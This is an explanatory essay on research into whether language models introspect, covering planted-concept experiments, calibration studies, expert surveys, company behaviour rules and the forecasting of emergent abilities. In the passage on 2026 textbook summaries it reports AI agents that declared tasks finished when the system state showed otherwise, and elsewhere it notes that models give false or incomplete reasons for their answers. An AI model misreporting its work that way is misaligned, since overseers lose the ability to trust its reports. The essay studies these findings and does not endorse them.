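The philosopher Derek Shiller calls the results messy in a December 2026 review. That seems fair, since the same document helps one model and hurts another, and two groups get opposite results from Llama 3.1 405B. But the researchers' positions are closer than their papers' titles suggest.

Singh and colleagues are the most sceptical, but they accept that some open models detect injections with few false claims and that the input text can't explain this. They also expect that models could learn to tell an injection from a strange prompt. They deny that the results so far show second-order monitoring, and few disagree. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say they don't claim to have established it, and describe their result as "intervention reporting".

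Lederman and Mahowald accept that many of the detections at some layers result from a bias towards answering "yes", and that models mostly guess what the planted concept is. They still conclude that open models "seem able to introspect". Macar and colleagues likewise treat naming the concept as the less interesting half of the task and base their argument on models detecting that one was planted.

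They therefore disagree mainly over whether a detector of internal oddness counts as introspective. It does under Comșa and Shanahan's causal definition, since the report is accurate and the altered state causes it. It probably also does under the definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, because someone who sees only the text cannot detect the injection. Singh and colleagues would also require the detector to represent the oddness as a fact about the model's own processing. They suggest looking for signs that the model uses the signal for something else, such as hedging an answer when its processing has gone wrong. Macar's gates don't yet provide such signs. Many are active around negative answers in ordinary text, which makes them look more like a general habit of saying "no" than a record of the model's own condition.

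## What experts said, and which results changed their minds

Only a small group of researchers runs experiments on planted concepts, and most people who work on AI have never published a view on them. Surveys of the wider field cover related questions. Companies publish rules for how their models should behave, which give some idea of what their staff think the models can do. A few people have said enough over the years to show how their views developed.

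### Surveys of neighbouring questions

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models come from. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, just before Kadavath and colleagues published their study. Of the respondents who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense".

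The 327 respondents were about 5% of the people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and they were much more likely to agree (61%) than Europeans (31%). If Americans had made up 35% of the sample and the agreement rates among Americans and non-Americans had stayed the same, overall agreement would have been roughly 45%. The field was clearly divided, but the survey can't show which side was larger.

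The researchers told respondents to use whatever definition of "understand" they thought best. The statement was also about what some model *could* do, so a respondent could agree and still think, like Hofstadter, that GPT-3 was clueless. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests can measure understanding even in principle. Anyone who doubts that would probably also doubt that a model's written answers can show whether it knows itself.

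In October 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The researchers asked 912 of them whether, with typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028, "it will be possible for users to know the true reasons" for a system's choice. They used "true reasons" to mean that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand, whether or not the decision is right.

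Only 20% of the 912 respondents gave this better than even odds. The 2025 version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 26% put the chance below 10%, 35% put it between 10% and 40%, 20% put it at about even, 15% called it likely, and 5% called it very likely.

This question is the closest any of the surveys comes to asking about one of the four abilities, but respondents could have several reasons for saying no. Models might confabulate, or they might explain themselves accurately in terms too complicated for users. The answer also depends on which systems are considered. When the same survey asked whether at least *some* leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately, the median answer was an even chance. That question allows 15 more years, but it also asks about some leading systems instead of typical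 ones, so the difference between the answers doesn't only reflect expected progress.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They defined subjective experience as having a first-person perspective, with perceptions and feelings such as pleasure or pain. Among the respondents who estimated the probability that AI systems had it at given dates, the median was 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. The mean for 2024 was 12%, because a minority gave much higher estimates.

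That 1% doesn't show what the researchers thought about introspection. They were also asked which tasks an AI system would need subjective experience to perform at a human level, and there was no task for which a majority thought it was necessary. Someone who thinks experience is unnecessary for such tasks could easily believe that a model detects changes in its own activations but feels nothing. The reverse is also possible, since an animal might feel pain without being able to report it.

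A later survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), found that about 71% of researchers, and about 77% of senior researchers, didn't consider current systems such as ChatGPT intelligent. These systems ranked between ants and amoebas by the number of respondents who called them intelligent. Specialists in AI and computational linguistics were among the most sceptical, while about 45% of cognitive scientists considered the systems intelligent.

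These results don't show whether researchers grew more sceptical between 2022 and 2025, because the surveys asked different questions. The 51% from 2022 is about what a model could one day understand, while the 29% or so who didn't reject intelligence in 2025 were asked whether existing products are intelligent. No later survey appears to have repeated the question about understanding or the one about true reasons.

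Even a repeated survey would not show whether anyone had changed their mind. Suppose 20 of 100 experts think models can introspect, and then 200 people enter the field, 120 of whom think so. Support rises from 20% to 47% although nobody has changed their view. The field grew quickly after ChatGPT, so newcomers probably account for part of any shift in opinion.

### What companies ask of their models

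OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, ranks five outcomes in its section on expressing uncertainty. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A model can follow this ranking only if it can roughly tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so OpenAI evidently thinks that is a reasonable thing to ask. The ranking is much weaker evidence that OpenAI thinks its models already do it well. GPT-6.2 Astra tends to guess when it doesn't know, which suggests that they don't yet do it well.

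Anthropic treats the abilities differently in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The company asks Claude to be calibrated and to admit when it doesn't know something. It also asks for faithful self-explanation, meaning that the reasoning Claude writes before an answer should reflect the true reasoning behind its behaviour. It accepts that research has shown Claude has some ability to detect and control changes to its internal states. Yet it doesn't count Claude's statements about being conscious as evidence either way, because Claude learned to talk about itself from training text that includes documents like the constitution.

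That last position is the 2022 argument about LaMDA, now adopted as company policy. It also suits a business that would face awkward questions if it took such statements at face value, but the company had some evidence for it. Its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included an outside assessment by Eleos AI Research, led by the philosopher Robert Long. Eleos interviewed the model and found that its stance on its own consciousness changed dramatically with the context of the conversation. Because the model's statements depend so heavily on context, they are weak evidence of any stable fact behind them.

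Anthropic's research points the same way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents its technique as a way to uncover Claude's reasoning and reactions "that do not appear in its output". The technique would be less useful if researchers could rely on Claude to mention these things. Anthropic's working belief therefore seems to be that Claude can report some of its internal states, but that asking Claude is not yet a safe way to learn about them.

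### People whose views can be followed

Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind the most. In June 2022 he thought a system that knew its own strengths and weaknesses was at least decades away. A year later, he said in an interview that it is traumatic when core beliefs about the world start to collapse. He had never expected deep thinking to come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction. He changed his mind because of what AI systems could do in general, and didn't cite the calibration studies or any other test of whether a model knows what it knows.

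The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that he, too, was influenced by Hofstadter, taking from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* the idea that self-reference would be central to intelligence and so to AI. AI systems now outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks, he writes, yet nobody had to build self-reference into them, and their ability to talk about themselves came as a by-product. He doesn't count the instructions that tell a model its name and role, which it doesn't need to behave intelligently.

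Aaronson did change how he thinks about intelligence, but that change has little to do with self-knowledge. A model can talk fluently about itself and be wrong, as Gemini was when it described reading its poem aloud.

Robert Long's view changed less, because he had started from a more open position. In 2023 he thought that models might acquire something like introspection if researchers trained them for it. In *Can AI systems introspect?*, his response to Lindsey's study of planted concepts, he accepts that the study indicates "some ability to report internal" representations and calls the capabilities very impressive. Nobody had trained Claude for that task, so the result went beyond what he had proposed. He also stresses that Claude usually failed, and that it's unclear how such abilities relate to what people call introspection. Together with the Eleos interviews from the same year, this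 suggests that Long trusts reports about planted concepts more than reports about feelings, which is reasonable because researchers can check only the former.

Lindsey was surprised by his own results. In Scientific American, apparently before his study came out, he guessed that Claude's reports of experience were probably made up. Afterwards, he told VentureBeat that "the striking thing is that the model has this one step of meta", meaning that Claude recognised that it was thinking about betrayal, as well as talking about it. He said he hadn't expected models to be able to do this without explicit training. His surprise was only about the detection, and it is compatible with his earlier guess because a model that detects a planted concept can still make up what it says about its feelings.

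#### Sceptics who accepted part of the evidence

Kyle Mahowald and Harvey Lederman are the clearest case of sceptics who accepted a later result. Mahowald had co-written a study which found that near-identical models could predict a model's grammatical preferences as well as the model itself could. He and Lederman then helped write the reply to Comșa and Shanahan, which argued that a model introspects only if it has an advantage over outsiders in learning about itself. They later wrote in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that recent work "has shown that AI models can introspect", and credited Lindsey with demonstrating privileged access.

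They said this because of new evidence, and did not have to lower their standard. They had asked for a model to have an advantage over outsiders, and a model that detects a planted concept has one.

They also describe the grammar study more narrowly now, as showing that "some (smaller) models" fail to introspect about their knowledge of language. Size doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Song and colleagues tested models with up to 405 billion parameters, the same size as one of the two models that Lederman and Mahowald later found could detect a disturbance. It seems more likely that noticing a disturbance is easier for a model than reporting which of two sentences it assigns a higher probability.

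Lederman and Mahowald then moved the other way on a narrower point, withdrawing a claim that had favoured introspection. They had lost confidence in their comparison between a model's answers about itself and its answers about another model. They added an appendix explaining why their earlier analysis was incomplete, and few people in this dispute have withdrawn a claim so openly.

Murray Shanahan's views from 2022 and 2025 are compatible, although he may seem to have changed his mind. In 2022 he argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, but he accepted words like "know" as shorthand for precisely defined mechanisms. In 2025 he and Comșa called Gemini's guess about its temperature a minimal case of introspection, using a definition that requires little more than an accurate report with the right cause. Miles Turpin showed in 2023 that models give false reasons for their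 answers, and in 2024 he helped show that they can predict their own behaviour. Those results are also compatible, because they concern different abilities.

### Why one result moved people by different amounts

Lindsey found his own result surprising, but David Cox of IBM Research said in IBM's *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts* that he was "not entirely surprised". Cox would expect a model to monitor its own processing to the extent that this helps with its training tasks, and he doubted that the result deserved much philosophising yet.

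The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that training is unlikely to teach models to introspect. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that others wrote, so looking at its own activations would seldom help. Training on people's preferences rewards knowing what users like. Training on problems with checkable answers might reward some self-monitoring, but a model can usually tell whether its approach is failing by rereading what it has written, as it would with anyone's text.

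The essay adds that a model that can introspect might never do so when it writes "I". Suppose a model has to continue a Reddit thread in which one user asks another what they see when they look inward. The model's own states are irrelevant to what the second user will write, and most of the first-person text that a model learns from is like this. A model that can introspect about one thing also may not be able to introspect about others. One could surely train a model to count how often someone had duplicated its activations at neighbouring words, but it is not obvious why that would make it good at reporting anything else.

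These are good reasons to expect little introspection from ordinary training, though the essay accepts that developers could train for it deliberately. They are weaker reasons to doubt that introspection could arise as a by-product of something useful. If models use the same form of certain concepts for both reasoning and speech, as Anthropic's July 2026 study claims, then training for better reasoning could make some internal states reportable even if it never rewarded the reports. The essay raises this possibility for people, who may be able to introspect on whatever enters a shared mental workspace, but finds no convincing reason to expect the same of language models.

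These starting points matter a great deal. Suppose that Lindsey's results are five times as likely if models can introspect as if they can't. By Bayes' rule, a person's odds that models can introspect should then rise fivefold. Someone who thought introspection 80% likely should now think it 95% likely, and someone who started at 10% should go to 36%. The second person's estimate rises more, but they are still a sceptic, while the first can truthfully say that the results didn't surprise them.

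People also disagree about the factor of five. If a general push towards answering "yes" would have produced nearly the same results, the factor might be only 1.5, and the person who started at 10% should go no higher than about 14%. Shiller (2026) argues roughly this in *LLM Introspection*. He repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how many of the results simpler explanations could account for. Assuming that training is unlikely to produce introspection, he concludes that these explanations "generally undermine the case" for it. He makes an exception for models that outsiders can't examine, but thinks researchers inside the companies now have to show that those models are different.

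Singh and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can never establish a strong claim of introspection. A higher detection rate in the next Claude model would do little to change their view, because they would want to know what the model's report is computed from.

### How the field is summarised in 2026

Researchers' summaries of each other's work are another sign of what has become accepted. In their 2026 textbook, van Duijn and colleagues treat the calibration results of 2022 as established. They write that Kadavath and colleagues showed models could assess what they know "rather accurately", and that several later studies replicated and extended this. They caution that this ability varies with the task and the model, that training with human feedback made GPT-4's calibration worse, and that different ways of asking for confidence measure different things.

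They are more guarded about introspection, where they think the evidence supports limited access at best. They find even less evidence that models *use* what they can detect about themselves. For example, they cite AI agents that reported tasks as finished when the state of the computer system showed otherwise. They recommend building checks into the software around a model instead of relying on the model to notice problems.

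Specialists summarise the same experiments quite differently. Lederman and Mahowald write of "growing evidence" that models can introspect, while Singh and colleagues call the conclusion premature. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) still presents the question as open, though it describes Lindsey's result as looking a lot like introspection. So a student in 2026 learns, with caveats, that models have some idea of what they know, and that experts still disagree about whether models can introspect.

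### Results and stated changes of view

Researchers rarely announce that they have changed their minds, so the table below surely misses many who did. It lists a change only where the person described it or plainly accepted something that their earlier work had questioned. "None found" means that no such statement turned up, even if the result was influential. The best example is the calibration studies, which shaped how developers test their models, though nobody appears to have said that the studies changed their mind.

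| Result | Who reported or showed a change of view | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 rejects nonsense when the prompt allows it, 2020–2022 | None found. Davis judged it probably better than chance but unreliable | – |
| Base models are well calibrated and can learn to predict their own success, 2022 | None found | – |
| General abilities of newer AI systems, by 2023 | Hofstadter | Towards much greater machine intelligence, not self-knowledge in particular |
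| Post-training makes GPT-4's calibration worse, 2023 | None found | – |
| Models leave out what influenced their answers, 2023–2025 | None found | – |
| Models predict themselves better than a second model can, 2024 | None found | – |
| Models know their own grammatical preferences no better than near-twins do, 2025 | None found. Lederman and Mahowald later described the result more narrowly | – |
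| Claude sometimes detects planted concepts, 2025 | Lindsey, who hadn't expected it without training | Towards introspection |
| The same result | Lederman and Mahowald, by accepting it as privileged access | Towards introspection |
| Longer prompts reduce "yes" answers about oneself, 2026 | Lederman and Mahowald | Away from direct access, for one of their controls |
| Strange prompts and other controls imitate detection, 2026 | None found. Shiller and Singh and colleagues remain sceptical | – |
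| AI systems succeed without built-in self-reference, by 2026 | Aaronson | Away from self-reference as the key to intelligence |

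## What the episode shows about forecasting new capacities

Few researchers announced a change of mind about self-knowledge, but several had said beforehand what language models could or couldn't do. Comparing those statements with later results gives a rough idea of how foreseeable the findings were. Since 2022, machine-learning researchers have also argued more broadly about whether anyone can predict a larger model's abilities before it is built.

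### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Researchers can predict a large model's loss, the average penalty for its guesses about the next token, quite well. It falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and computing power. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that specific abilities are much less predictable, just as the weather on any single day is harder to predict than the average for a season. For example, no GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got even 1% of three-digit additions right. The model with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

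*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. By this definition, nobody could predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller models. Its examples include P(True), the method in which a model judges whether its own answer is correct. In the 2022 Anthropic study, P(True) outperformed more standard measures of confidence only in the largest model, with 52 billion parameters.

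That example is weaker than it looks because it concerns which of two methods works better. Both methods could improve smoothly with size, and one could still overtake the other at some point. Kadavath and colleagues found that models got better at evaluating their own answers as size increased in almost all cases, so there may not have been a sudden change at 52 billion parameters.

### How a metric can create a jump

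Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all five digits are right, so the expected score is

$$\text{exact match} = p^5$$

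The expected number of wrong digits is $5(1-p)$. Here are four imaginary models, each ten times the size of the one before.

| Parameters | Chance of getting a digit right | Exact match | Wrong digits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 10 billion | 50% | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 100 billion | 70% | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| 1 trillion | 90% | 59.0% | 0.5 |

The underlying skill rises by 20 percentage points at each step, but the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 sums, the smallest model would have a 78% chance of getting none right, so a researcher might easily conclude that it can't add at all.

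Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by roughly how many digits were wrong, the jumps disappeared. When they kept exact-match scoring but used more test questions, even the smaller models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claims of emergent abilities in the BIG-Bench tests relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores, either exact match or whether the model's top choice was correct.

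Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought this didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. One problem is that people usually want the right sum, and an answer with a single wrong digit can be off by tens of thousands. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden on a yes-or-no score and gradual on a finer one. A forecaster cares more about whether the finer score would have given any warning. In the table it would, since three rows are enough to guess the fourth, but real tasks are harder to predict. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six tasks improved in models whose accuracy was still close to chance, but they couldn't tell from this when accuracy would start to rise.

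Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored exam questions by the probability a model gave the right option, and performance still rose sharply only after the pretraining loss fell below a threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve at a given difficulty without enough layers, regardless of the metric.

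The metric therefore explains many of the jumps but not all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump still appears with a different metric, a different slice of the data and a different prompt, and whether anyone can find a mechanism behind it.

### Predicting abilities before they appear

OpenAI tried to predict some of GPT-4's abilities in advance. Shortly after training began, it very accurately predicted the final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Before training ended, it also registered predictions of how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, having set aside the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. These predictions were also good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.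 On one task, for example, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Later researchers found that success like this depends on the task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that realistic changes to the training data, the task or the experimental set-up can alter the relationship between loss and performance so much that the formula no longer fits. On some tasks, performance falls as models get larger or shows no trend.

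More flexible methods do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the past accuracy and losses of open models and used it to predict their later accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) sets an easier target, estimating roughly the best performance post-trained models can reach rather than how a particular model will perform.

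Chance also affects whether and when a model gains a new capacity. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared copies of small models that differed only in the random numbers training started from. Only some of the smallest copies learned to continue a simple repeating sequence, but all ten copies did at each of two larger sizes. Larger models were more likely to learn the skill, but size didn't determine when a given copy would learn it.

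Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when small models would learn a new ability. Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting point, and watched for a component that attends to the previous token. The time this component formed predicted when the model would learn to continue repeated patterns, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 means a perfect match in order. The warning typically came 975 training steps ahead, about 15% of the training. The strongest published alternative would have predicted the same time for all 30 models.

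This works only when researchers have already named the ability and know its precursor, and so far it has worked only in small models. Introspection met neither condition in 2020. Researchers might watch future models for the "evidence carrier" features that help Gemma detect planted concepts, but they found these features only after they had found the ability.

### What a model's size could have revealed

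The trend in the July 2022 calibration curves suggested that larger base models would be better calibrated. GPT-4's base model was almost perfectly calibrated, which supported this prediction.

Even the trend toward better calibration in larger models depends on how calibration is measured. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters, and the more capable ones were no better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had used lettered options, so part of the improvement they saw may have come from larger models handling that format better.

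The same paper offers a theory of when models should be calibrated. Suppose a model is 70% confident in a group of answers but gets only 60% right. It could reduce its training penalty by making those answers a little less probable, and pretraining should produce such an easy improvement. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when a base model answers directly. It gives no reason to expect good calibration after training on rewards, or when a model has to reason its way to an answer it can't foresee.

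The results fit. On maths problems, base models became *under*confident when they reasoned step by step. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often won by a small margin. The researchers also trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how a model's answers would be distributed. The better this worked, the better calibrated the model was. The test doesn't require the right answers, so someone could use it to forecast a model's calibration before marking any of its work. (The researchers point out that others had made versions of these predictions before.)

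Forecasters couldn't have predicted from a model's size alone that post-training would damage its calibration, but they could have from knowing how the training worked. Size was no better a guide to introspection. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best at detecting planted concepts, but there was no clear order among the other seven Claude models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives a cleaner comparison because it holds size constant, using one 32-billion-parameter model. The model's rate of correct detection was 14 points higher than its rate of false claims after brief training on pairs of better and worse answers, but 14 points lower after training on the better answers alone.

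### Scoring the forecasts

The table includes both forecasts and claims that models lacked an ability, because people often treat such claims as predictions about the next model.

| Date | Claim | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Lacker: GPT-3 doesn't quite know how to say "I don't know" | It rejected most nonsense when the prompt offered a way to do so | Right about the default prompt, wrong as a limit on the model |
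| June 2022 | Hofstadter: a system that knows its own strengths and weaknesses is at least decades away | A month later, a trained model predicted its success on trivia well, but not on unfamiliar tasks | Wrong if calibration on familiar tasks is enough, unresolved for anything stricter |
| July 2022 | Kadavath and colleagues: models tuned for a specific purpose, such as with human feedback, "will not be so well-calibrated" | GPT-4's calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training, and other models followed | Right |
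| March 2023 | *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*: calibration "may increase with scale" | GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5, but later work on base models found no link | Too vague |
| 2023 | Long: models might acquire something like introspection | Some models predict themselves better than a second model can, and some detect planted concepts | Too vague, since it depends on "something like" |
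| Late 2023 | AI researchers: only 20% give better than even odds that users in 2028 can know a system's true reasons | The date hasn't arrived | Unresolved |
| October 2025 | Lindsey: introspective awareness "may continue to develop" | The claim has no date or measure | Too vague |

The most clearly successful forecast was also the least daring. Kadavath and colleagues had already found poor calibration in one model tuned with human feedback, so they were predicting that a problem they had seen would recur. The forecast was still useful, because *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes the same problem four years later.

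Some forecasts are too vague to score, mostly because they use "may" or "might". The forecast in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* would have been equally consistent with calibration getting worse. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* could have predicted, for example, that by the end of 2027 some released Claude model would detect and name 40% of the same 50 words, with false claims in at most 1% of control trials. Researchers reasonably avoid such numbers in a paper about something else, but without them nobody can learn from the forecast.

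It is too early to score the 2028 question. Models still leave out many of the influences on their answers, which favours the doubters, but two years remain. The doubters' majority is not strong evidence in itself either. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that wording changed the answers a great deal. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 34 years when asked for the probability by a given year, and within 17 years when asked for the year at a given probability. The combined estimate was 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2060 estimate from a similar survey the year before.

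### Four candidate lessons

#### A failed prompt is weak evidence of inability

GPT-3 stopped answering nonsense questions once its prompt included "yo be real", and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues raised a model's detection rate from almost zero to 39.9% by adding text to the prompt. Ganguli and colleagues had warned that whole areas of a model's competence may remain unknown until someone happens to type the right input.

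Explanations for a failure can also be wrong. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of word meanings when given one solved example. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training was the cause, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. According to Wei and colleagues, Google's PaLM later beat chance without such a redesign, mainly because it was larger.

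Taken too far, this lesson would make it impossible to show that a model lacks an ability. Repeated failures are evidence that the ability is absent. Suppose that a model with the ability still fails on 80% of prompts, while a model without it always fails. One failure multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 0.8. Ten independent failures multiply them by about 0.11, which turns an even chance into roughly 10%. Researchers' prompts tend to resemble each other, so in practice ten failures count for less. Knowing the mechanism can provide stronger evidence, because no prompt will help a model that has too few layers for the retrieval task.

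#### A pass may come by an easier route

GPT-3 sometimes spotted nonsense by matching words, and Gemini judged its sampling temperature by reading the sentence it had written. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that some supposedly emergent abilities are explained by memory, knowledge of language, and working out the task from examples in the prompt. A forecaster who mistakes these simpler skills for a new capacity will expect too much of the next model.

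Sometimes the easier version of a capacity is enough. A doctor deciding which of a model's answers to check doesn't need to know whether its low confidence comes from self-inspection or from recognizing that the question is hard. Critics can also always think of another easier route after a model has passed a test, so the objection that it took one is most useful when it makes a prediction that could fail. One such objection was that planted concepts merely push a model towards "yes". This implied that two opposite pushes couldn't both work, but sometimes both did.

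#### Claims need an outside baseline

A model's AUROC of 0.86 for predicting its own success is weak evidence of self-knowledge if a different model trained on the same record also scores 0.86. Forecasts of new abilities also need to be compared with a baseline. Howe's correlation is impressive partly because the best existing method couldn't distinguish between the 30 models.

A baseline can also hide something real, as it did when the models being compared mostly got the same questions right. An outsider who does just as well doesn't show that the model lacks inner access, just as a friend who sees a woman blush doesn't show that she can't feel it. Calibration doesn't require an outsider for comparison, because a model that is right 80% of the time when it says "80%" is useful even if someone else could have produced the same number.

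#### Forecasters must fix the definition first

In 2022 the main question was whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy, but by 2025 it was whether a model could report a state that researchers had planted in it. A 2020 forecast that models would "know what they know" could therefore have been judged right in 2022, wrong when chat training worsened GPT-4's calibration, and partly right in 2025.

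However, nobody in 2020 could have written the definition that researchers used in 2025, because it grew out of later results and methods for altering a model's activations. If researchers had committed to calibration as the definition, they might never have tested whether models could detect concepts planted in those activations. A precise definition can also be a bad one, as exact-match scoring shows. The sensible compromise is to keep scoring the old question by its old definition and give the new question a new name, so that progress on one isn't mistaken for progress on the other.

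### Hindsight, and guesses made beforehand

Anyone who draws these lessons already knows how the experiments turned out, and it is easy to find a rule that fits known results. The forecasts are also a biased sample. People remember Hofstadter's because he is famous and was at least partly wrong, while cautious predictions from less prominent researchers are hard to find. Researchers also publish few papers about abilities that never appeared.

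One episode can't validate a forecasting method. Someone guessing by coin toss has a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five yes-or-no forecasts right, and the table has fewer than five clear scores. Those scores also aren't independent, because they concern similar models and overlapping questions. To test a rule such as "ignore single failed prompts", researchers would have to apply it to many abilities chosen before seeing any results, including some that models never developed.

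Some forecasters have recorded their predictions in advance, though not about self-knowledge. OpenAI did so with its predictions of GPT-4's programming performance and said it hoped the practice would become common in the field. Howe time-stamped every prediction before the data existed, set conditions that would count as failure, and reported that four of those conditions had occurred.

Researchers seem never to have collected colleagues' guesses before publishing a major result on self-knowledge. The 2028 survey question comes closest, but it asks about explanations that users can understand rather than about any particular experiment. The only other evidence is people's recollections. Lindsey's surprise at his own results is fairly credible, since hindsight usually makes people remember being less surprised than they were. For the same reason, David Cox's remark that he was "not entirely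 surprised" is hard to interpret.

The week before publication, Anthropic could have sent 20 outside researchers a short questionnaire that described the experiment and asked how often Opus 4.1 would detect and name the planted word. If most had answered close to zero, there would be a record that the actual rate of about 20% was a surprise, whereas answers of mostly 20% or more would have shown that Cox's reaction was typical of the field.
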